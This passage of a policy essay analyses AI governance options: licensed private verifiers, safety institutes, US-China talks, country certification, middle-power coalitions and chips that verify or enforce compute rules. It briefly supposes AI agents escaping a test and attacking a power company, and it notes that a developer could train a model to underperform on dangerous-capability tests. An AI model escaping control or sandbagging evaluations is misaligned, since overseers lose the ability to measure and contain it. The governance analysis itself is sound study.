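In 2025 OpenAI asked California to treat companies that signed the EU code, or agreed to federal testing, as complying with the state's rules. This would have spared companies duplicate work, but it would also have made California's enforcement depend on agreements that companies can decline to sign.

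### Licensed private regulators

In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license private companies to regulate AI developers. The government would set the required results, such as an acceptable level of risk, and each private regulator would devise its own way of achieving them. Developers would have to buy regulation from one of these companies. The government would take away the licence of a regulator whose clients failed to achieve the results. Hadfield and Clark hoped that competition would produce better methods than a government agency could devise.

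Fathom, a non-profit that supported SB 813, proposes a voluntary version in which a developer that wants partial protection from lawsuits must get a certificate from an "independent verification organisation". Scholl points out in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that these organisations, unlike Hadfield and Clark's regulators, could not impose a meaningful penalty on a client without losing their income from it. The developer would therefore lose only its legal protection, which means little to a company that doesn't expect to be sued.

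Scholl objects that developers would choose the most lenient verifier, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid the agencies to rate the bundles. If one agency would not award the top rating, AAA, the bank could take its business to another. The government had approved the agencies, as it would approve the verifiers, but they still lost customers by being strict, and leniency carried little risk. Standard & Poor's, one of the largest agencies, settled the main government lawsuit over its ratings only in 2015, for $1.375 billion, and stayed in business.

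Scholl adds that some customers might also prefer a lenient verifier. Someone buying a building wants strict fire rules because a fire would destroy their own property. A company buying an AI model may care more about the model's features, since much of the harm from an accident could fall on other people.

Supporters can reply that a verifier that certifies unsafe models loses its licence and all its future income. Whether this is enough depends mainly on how quickly the government finds out. Suppose an honest verifier earns 10 a year indefinitely, while a lax one earns more until the government closes it. If both discount future income at 10% a year, the honest verifier's income is worth 100 today. A lax verifier that earns L a year for T years has income worth

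10L(1 − 1.1^−T)

| Lax verifier's income per year | Value if closed after 2 years | After 5 years | After 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 26 | 57 | 102 |
| 30 | 52 | 114 | 204 |

If being lax raises a verifier's income by half, the verifier must avoid punishment for about 12 years to profit from it. If being lax triples its income, five years is enough. A government that waited for a disaster before acting would probably be too slow. It could instead retest some certified models every year, but it would then need much of the expertise it had hoped to buy from the private sector.

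The government must also be willing to revoke a verifier's licence. Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. If there were only two or three AI verifiers, closing one could leave many developers without a certificate.

Assigning verifiers to developers at random would stop developers from shopping around. In 2010, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study such a system for credit ratings, but the Commission never adopted one. Scholl argues that random assignment would remove the competition that Fathom relies on to improve testing. It would end competition for clients, but verifiers could still compete on accuracy if the government retested models and gave more assignments to the verifiers whose certificates held up. That would again require the government to run good tests of its own.

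### Safety institutes that can only measure

Most countries have been more cautious than the EU about giving their AI evaluators power. Schwab and colleagues surveyed AI rules in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but excluding the United States and China, as they stood on 30 July 2026. Eleven had a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office could act on what it found. None of the national safety institutes had enforcement powers. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, has no legal mandate and tests only the models companies submit.

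The survey found 136 provisions on evaluation, six of them in binding law. Only two of those six, one in the EU and one in South Korea, required the company that built a model to have it evaluated or assessed. Ninety of the 136 provisions allowed self-assessment, and 30 allowed an independent evaluator. Most provisions named a kind of test but did not specify what result counts as a pass.

These findings cover only formal powers. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", so an institute without formal powers may still have influence if a ministry backs it. The survey's categories come partly from the AI Act, which may bias the comparison in the EU's favor. This matters less for the finding about institutes, since it is fairly easy to check whether a law lets a body impose penalties.

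The American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also relies on voluntary agreements. By May 2026 it had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Hatheway. Developers may have accepted the institutes because the institutes cannot punish them, so a company risks only the exposure of its secrets. Companies also had other reasons to cooperate, since government testers may know about weapons and cyberattacks from classified sources, and a good report may help to sell a model or discourage new laws.

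The existing agreements don't show which of these motives is at work, because no one offered the companies a choice between an institute with enforcement powers and one without. Signing the EU code doesn't prove that developers accept an enforcer either, since the AI Act already bound them. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the British institute access to its model Mythos 5.1 before release, yet a few days later the company committed to having outside evaluators inside it. The case confirms that a developer can withhold a model from a tester that relies on voluntary access, but not that Anthropic did so for fear of punishment.

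There would be better evidence of why developers cooperate with a testing institute if its findings started to put them at greater risk. This may already have happened with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which forced Anthropic to disable two models in June 2026, and a bad test result could now plausibly lead to a similar order. If developers have since submitted fewer models, or submitted them later, that would support the view that they cooperated because the centre was harmless. If they have kept submitting models they expect to do badly, that would count against it.

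The EU's AI Office held informal talks with developers for a year before gaining the power to fine them on 2 August 2026. Researchers could also compare what each company volunteered before and after that date, leaving out anything the law required it to report. A company that became less open might fear punishment, or its lawyers might have become more careful about what they put in writing. These reasons would be easier to separate if a government proposed to let its institute penalize developers, with strict secrecy and a right of appeal. A developer that still objected would probably be objecting to the penalties themselves.

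## Proposals for an international AI authority

The European Union can fine American and Chinese developers, but only in connection with its own market. No government has legal authority over both the American and Chinese AI industries. An international authority would therefore need either the consent of both countries or control over something their developers need, such as customers or chips.

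### What Washington and Beijing have said

President Trump has rejected an international AI regulator. According to VOA, he said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote after a summit with China in September 2026 that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States has also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI.

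Trump told reporters after the summit that the United States led China by at least a year. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A leader in the two-developer game reasons the same way when its outside option, an open race, is very good. A fairer enforcer would lower q, the chance of a wrongful penalty, but complying is worth only 3 even under a perfect enforcer, so a leader that expected more than 3 from an open race would refuse even that enforcer.

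In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue against such agreements because the United States would keep its promises while its rivals cheated and caught up. They also doubt that anyone could check compliance, because inspectors would need access to valuable models and code that companies and governments would refuse to share. But their claim that AI safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations" goes too far, since the Soviet Union accepted American inspectors at a missile factory. However, a sensor protected the missile designs there, and nobody has yet built an equivalent for AI.

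China's position is less clear. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. President Xi Jinping himself called for AI to remain under human control, and did so again in November, but he did not propose slower development or an outside enforcer in either reported remark.

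China has been more open than the United States to international bodies. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. But in a 2023 statement of principles, China insisted that all countries have an equal right to develop AI and opposed using technological monopolies to hold others back. A slowdown that froze each country's position would preserve the American lead, so China has an obvious reason to reject it.

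The U.S. and Chinese governments agree more about the dangers. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article, lists four that worry officials in many countries: cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. It recommends a narrow agreement that covers which models to watch, testing before release, and prompt reporting of serious incidents. Governments could accept all of this and still disagree about who may punish a developer that skips the tests.

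Rivals may find it easier to keep a weapon from others than to limit themselves. In May 2026 Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said that the United States and China would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) argue in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that only one multilateral approach to powerful military technology has a strong precedent, which is to combine limits on who may have the technology with norms about how to use it.

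Emery-Xu and his co-authors find no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. This warning is useful but depends on what counts as a substitute. A government that gives up one weapon usually keeps others, so almost any successful ban could fit this pattern. They also reconsider an international monopoly over the most advanced AI, similar to the one the Baruch Plan proposed for uranium. They expect it to need less intrusive monitoring but to erode national sovereignty.

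### The dialogue and the incident channel

At the September summit, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November. They also agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents, according to the White House statement quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House also said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese government's version, reproduced in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still uses the term AI.

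These promises commit the two governments to talk and open the channel. They include no inspections, penalties or rules for developers. Stan notes that the White House did not say what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what notice each side would give the other. By 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

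A working channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese electricity company. China might think the American government had ordered the attack and retaliate. A prompt warning would make mistaken retaliation less likely. But a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident, so the warning would be more convincing with evidence such as the agents' records, though these might show a rival how the model works.

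Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later, and Bessent then announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. He specified that "no major military operation" should start without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

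VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this promise. Without an agreed text, either side could later deny having broken it. Even a written promise would be hard to enforce, because an officer who approves whatever a machine recommends is still involved in the decision.

The dialogue also left the two countries free to use their economic power against each other. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

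### The June suspension and an enforcer in Washington

The United States could try to enforce standards abroad without a treaty, because much of the world uses American models. Other countries saw what that might be like in June 2026, when export controls on two Anthropic models suspended foreigners' access for two weeks, even though foreign customers had broken no rule.

American customers lost them too, but they could complain to their representatives. A hospital in France or a bank in Japan had no vote in the country that made the decision. In the game, such customers face a wrongful penalty from an enforcer they did not choose.

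Foreign customers can protect themselves by relying less on American models. Suppose a foreign business earns 10 a year with an American model and 9 with a weaker one from a supplier it trusts. If an interruption in service costs it 8, it should switch once it expects interruptions in more than one year out of eight. Each customer that switches leaves Washington with less power to enforce anything abroad. An American enforcer would therefore weaken itself if it used its power often or without explanation.

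One two-week suspension is weak evidence of how an American enforcer would normally behave, and officials may have had a sound safety reason for it. The episode also showed how fast a national government can act, whereas the UN Security Council took more than three years to impose sanctions after North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

### Three declarations in four months

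Governments and companies that wanted common standards issued three declarations between September and December 2026.

| | Joint statement, September | Paris Call, 9 November | Dumfries House Principles, 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 21 countries and the EU | Six governments and ten companies | King Charles III and Demis Hassabis; executives of six big companies attended the launch |
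| Absent | At least 145 of the UN's 193 members | The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta | Meta and xAI were not among the companies named at the launch |
| Penalty | No legal penalty, since it is not a treaty | None announced | None |

The September statement had the most government support, although even with every EU member it covered at most 48 countries.

Companies made their most specific promises in the Paris Call. Canada, France, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands signed it, as did Anthropic, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere. BetaKit reports that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong, but that nobody had yet explained how the commitments would be enforced.

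Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, though they had signed Trump's White House Accord six weeks earlier. Neither document has penalties, so fear of punishment does not easily explain the difference. The Paris Call involves foreign governments and common technical standards, and the companies may have expected these to grow into binding rules. They may also have wanted to avoid annoying a president who had attacked globalist regulation.

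The Dumfries House Principles are less demanding. They state that developers and businesses that use AI should share responsibility for foreseeable harm. The National reports that executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended the launch at Buckingham Palace, but attending did not commit their companies to anything. The principles are also not meant to shape future regulation.

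### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an organisation that would certify countries instead of companies:

1. The organisation sets minimum safety standards for civilian AI.
2. Each country writes the standards into law, and its own regulator licenses developers, advanced models and large data centres.
3. The organisation checks whether the country has adopted the laws and can enforce them.
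4. Certified countries refuse products that contain AI from uncertified ones. They also refuse to sell advanced chips to uncertified countries.

International aviation works in a similar way. A UN agency audits each country's air safety but cannot ground a plane. The American aviation regulator can then bar the airlines of a country that does not meet the standards.

Certifying countries would protect secrets, because a developer would deal with its own government rather than foreign inspectors. But a government may be lenient with a company it hopes will win the AI race. Trager and colleagues cite a remark by Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, that people might trust a lift less if the building's owner inspected it. The organisation they propose would monitor companies directly if a government asked, but a government with something to hide wouldn't ask.

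Even a careful developer would lose its foreign customers if its country lost certification because another company had cheated or the regulator was weak. That risk would give careful developers a reason to demand better regulation at home, but it might also make them oppose the whole system.

The ozone treaty used similar trade measures against countries that had not joined. Trager and colleagues add a stronger option, under which a country must enforce the trade restrictions to keep its own certificate. Governments normally have to coordinate to punish a cheat, because each can leave the work to others. Under this rule, a government that accepted an uncertified rival's exports would risk losing its own access to certified markets, so members would have to coordinate to let a cheat go unpunished.

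Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a key country left, others could leave in turn. Suppose there are five members, and access to their markets is worth 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 to each of the others. Membership costs each country 20, and members may not trade with outsiders. While all five belong, each does better by staying. If the largest leaves anyway after an election, the country with the market of 25 can stay and get 25 (45 from the other three markets, minus 20 for membership), or leave and get 30 from trading with the largest. It leaves too, and the remaining three then have even more reason to go. If the smallest country leaves instead, the others still do better by staying.

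Any member could therefore leave, but only the departure of a large one would threaten the agreement. Large countries could use the threat of leaving to demand favourable rules. Trager and colleagues call the organisation's governance a difficult issue because the interests of powerful countries diverge. One option they suggest is to reserve board seats for countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. This might persuade the United States and China to join, but it would also give them a large say in rules meant to restrain them.

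Someone would also have to keep the rules up to date. The 2023 proposal suggested licensing models trained with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, the threshold would have had to rise about ninetyfold by December 2026 to cover the same kind of model. If the board had needed unanimity to change it, any member could have blocked the increase, and the developers of many weaker models would have had to get licences.

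The proposal excludes AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues think civilian rules are more feasible and could serve as practice for military ones. But a government could escape certification by moving a project under military control, and governments that are most worried about each other are the most likely to do so.

Certification would reduce countries' fear of foreign inspectors, but they would still have reason to fear the organisation's board and the members with the largest markets. A country that sold little AI abroad and made its own chips would have less to fear from either.

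### A coalition of middle powers

Countries that want stricter standards could also act without the United States and China. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an article in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr urge India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members to combine their economic influence. These countries would admit AI products only if the developer had passed tests before release and submitted to independent audits. They could also share testing facilities and a system for reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr hope that such countries will agree on a plan before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

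Small markets could have more influence over developers if they acted together. Suppose a developer makes a profit of 0.5 in each of six countries, and passing a safety test costs it 1. If only one country required the test, the developer would leave that country. If all six accepted the same test, the developer would stay and make 3 − 1 = 2. If each required its own test, the developer would spend 6 to earn 3, so it would leave all six. The countries therefore need a shared test more than a shared enforcement agency.

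Each country would be tempted to admit a new model early so that its businesses could use it before their competitors. If four of the six did this, the developer could earn 2 without taking the test. Passing it would bring in another 1 from the last two countries, which would only cover the cost of the test. In this example, at least three countries must insist on the test for the developer to gain by taking it.

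Developers can also withhold their models from the coalition's market and bet that it will back down. McBride and Thierer point out that many AI companies have already refused to release models to European consumers because of the EU's rules. A larger coalition's market would be more expensive to abandon, but the coalition's own businesses and hospitals would suffer while they waited for a model. Customs officers also could not stop people from downloading an open-source model from abroad.

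The United States could retaliate, as Trump threatened to do over the EU's fine on Google, and many middle powers depend on American chips and models. A government that saw Anthropic's models become unavailable in June would have to consider whether Washington might deliberately cut off its access. China could also pressure countries that depend on its trade.

LaForge and Orr's proposal leaves the rules to countries that mostly do not build the leading models. This lowers the risk that the largest developers will capture the enforcer, but those developers might suspect the coalition of helping its own companies. France and the rest of the EU, for example, have an interest in protecting Mistral. The coalition could reduce that suspicion by letting scientists from outside its member countries review the tests and by giving foreign companies a right of appeal.

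Britain has shown interest in something similar. The National reports that the British government wanted to use its G20 presidency to build a "regulatory coalition of the willing", and that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, planned to present his ideas at the December summit in Florida. The United States, the summit's host, opposes a role for the G20 in governing AI.

A coalition can begin without the consent of the two leading countries, which is its main advantage over a treaty. But conditions on market access affect only what developers want to sell, so, like the American proposal for tests before release, they would do little about a dangerous model that a company used only inside its own laboratory.

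### Rules built into chips

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, would let AI chips do much of the inspecting. They argue that a trusted third party could solve the problem between rival states, but that no existing institution has the trust of all the major powers. Their mechanism would work like this:

1. A manufacturer seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second chip, called the guarantee processor.
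2. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can therefore record what the AI chip is doing.
3. The guarantee processor uses a secret digital key to sign a statement about this work. Processors on thousands of chips can combine their statements into one.
4. If someone tries to open the case, the device erases the key and can no longer sign anything. It might also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

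A developer could prove, for example, that it had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount or how the model works. This follows the same principle as managed access in chemical weapons inspections, except that a chip does the checking instead of a human inspector.

A chip that only verifies produces evidence and leaves the response to people. It could raise p, the chance of punishing a real breach, while lowering both q, the chance of punishing a compliant developer, and the loss of secrets. With p = 0.95 and q = 0.01 in the two-developer game, a penalty of about 2.1 is enough to secure compliance, and the leader, whose outside option is 2.5, would accept any penalty up to 50. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the only penalty that worked for the leader was exactly 5. If the evidence is very good, a fairly weak enforcer could therefore be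 enough, provided the leader's outside option is not too good.

In the enforcement version, the guarantee processor contains a set of rules and stops the AI chip from breaking them. It might halt a training run if the model proved too capable in a test, or refuse to run a large job without a current licence. Petrie and colleagues suggest this version for dealing with terrorists who do not fear punishment and states powerful enough to resist it.

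A chip that enforces the rules prevents breaches, so nobody has to decide afterwards whether to punish a powerful country. But its mistakes also take effect immediately. A software error might shut down a hospital's computers, and an appeal could come too late. A chip that only verified compliance would give people time to investigate before acting, just as American brokers' cases are now investigated before they can be expelled from their industry.

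Both versions depend on tests that measure what they are meant to measure. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, and that nobody yet knows how to rule this out reliably. A chip can prove that a model scored low on such a test, but not that the score reflects the model's full ability.

The two versions also need different levels of physical security. Ansari argues that tampering with a verification chip only has to leave evidence, as it does with the seals that nuclear inspectors use. This is enough because a broken seal is itself a reason to investigate. An enforcing chip has to stay in control or stop working when attacked, even by a government.

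### Who makes the chips

A chip can provide neutral inspection only if rivals trust the people who design and manufacture it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss the fear that a designer might leave a hidden way to control the chip. People have already speculated that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

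Aarne and Petrie propose publishing the designs so that anyone can examine them, and they consider having rivals work on a new design together. If rivals could not cooperate, two groups of countries could each supply their own guarantee processor. The device would stop if the processors disagreed, so a developer would have to fool both to cheat.

However, the double design makes wrongful stoppages more likely. Suppose each processor has a 10% chance of containing a secret weakness that permits cheating and a 1% chance of wrongly stopping the AI chip. If these risks are independent, the chance that both processors permit cheating falls to 1%, but the chance that at least one wrongly stops the chip rises to about 2%. Either group of countries could also stop the other's chips on purpose if it found a way to make its processor disagree.

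Rivals would have to watch the factories too. Aarne and Petrie want cameras, representatives from each group of countries, and detailed tests of a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors test a share r of the devices and n of them are compromised, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With a sample of one device in a thousand, the results are:

| Compromised devices | Chance that inspectors test at least one |
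|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

A government that wanted to train a large model in secret would need many compromised chips, so it would probably get caught if the tests could recognise them. But Aarne and Petrie warn that a thief might need only one such chip to steal a finished model. Sampling would almost never find it, so the system would have to rely on its other defences.

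Aarne and Petrie conclude that governments would eventually need an international body or forum to approve designs, oversee production and keep a register of chips, factories and data centres. Countries would thus need some common authority before they could trust the chips, which are supposed to make up for the lack of a trusted one. Its job would be narrower than judging every developer's conduct, and checking that a factory follows a published design leaves less room for opinion. Rivals might accept it more easily for these reasons, but they would still argue about who ran it.

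### Who updates the rules

Rules for AI go out of date, so somebody must be able to change the software in the guarantee processors. Petrie and colleagues would let each agreement decide who holds this power, from the chip's owner to a group of states. If the owner controls the rules, the chip cannot stop the owner from breaking them, but if a group of states does, those states gain considerable power over the owner's computers.

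Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip might have to install an update every three months or stop working. Suppose five states vote on each update, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing it over an unrelated quarrel.

| Votes needed | Chance that an update fails | Chance of at least one failure in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 23% | 64% |
| Four of five | 2% | 9% |
| Three of five | 0.1% | 0.5% |

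If updates required unanimity, a single state could stop everyone's chips by refusing one, and this would probably happen within a year. A lower voting threshold would make stoppages rarer but let a majority impose rules on the others, which is what the Soviet Union feared in 1946. Aarne and Petrie consider a set of basic rules that would apply whenever states failed to agree. A veto could then freeze the rules, which is less dangerous than stopping the chips, but the frozen rules might not cover a new danger.

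A country could leave the authority more easily if its chips only verified compliance with the rules than if they enforced it. Its rivals would at least know that something had changed when it stopped sending reports. Chips that enforced the rules might stop working within three months of the country's departure, unless the basic rules let them continue. Few countries would buy such chips for their armies or electricity grids if a rival could help decide whether they kept running.

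The enforcing version would therefore shift much of the fear from inspectors and judges to the chip's makers and the states that control its updates. The verifying version would leave less to fear, because a hidden flaw might cause a false report but should not be able to stop the chip. Countries would still have to agree on who could act on those reports.

A country can also avoid the problem by making its own chips. In November 2026, China was ordering few of the American chips it could legally buy because it was trying to build its own supply, according to Bessent, who thought it was probably many years behind. American export controls already gave it a strong reason to build that supply, and a proposal to put foreign-controlled processors in its computers would give it another.

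Ansari rates 20 ways of using hardware to govern AI and finds that those most useful for verifying a treaty are the least developed. He cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that another four years would pass before enough data centres had them. If the work had started in December 2026, the chips would have become widespread between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. In the meantime, data centres would keep installing chips that have no guarantee processor, and countries would have to register those chips or track them in some other way.
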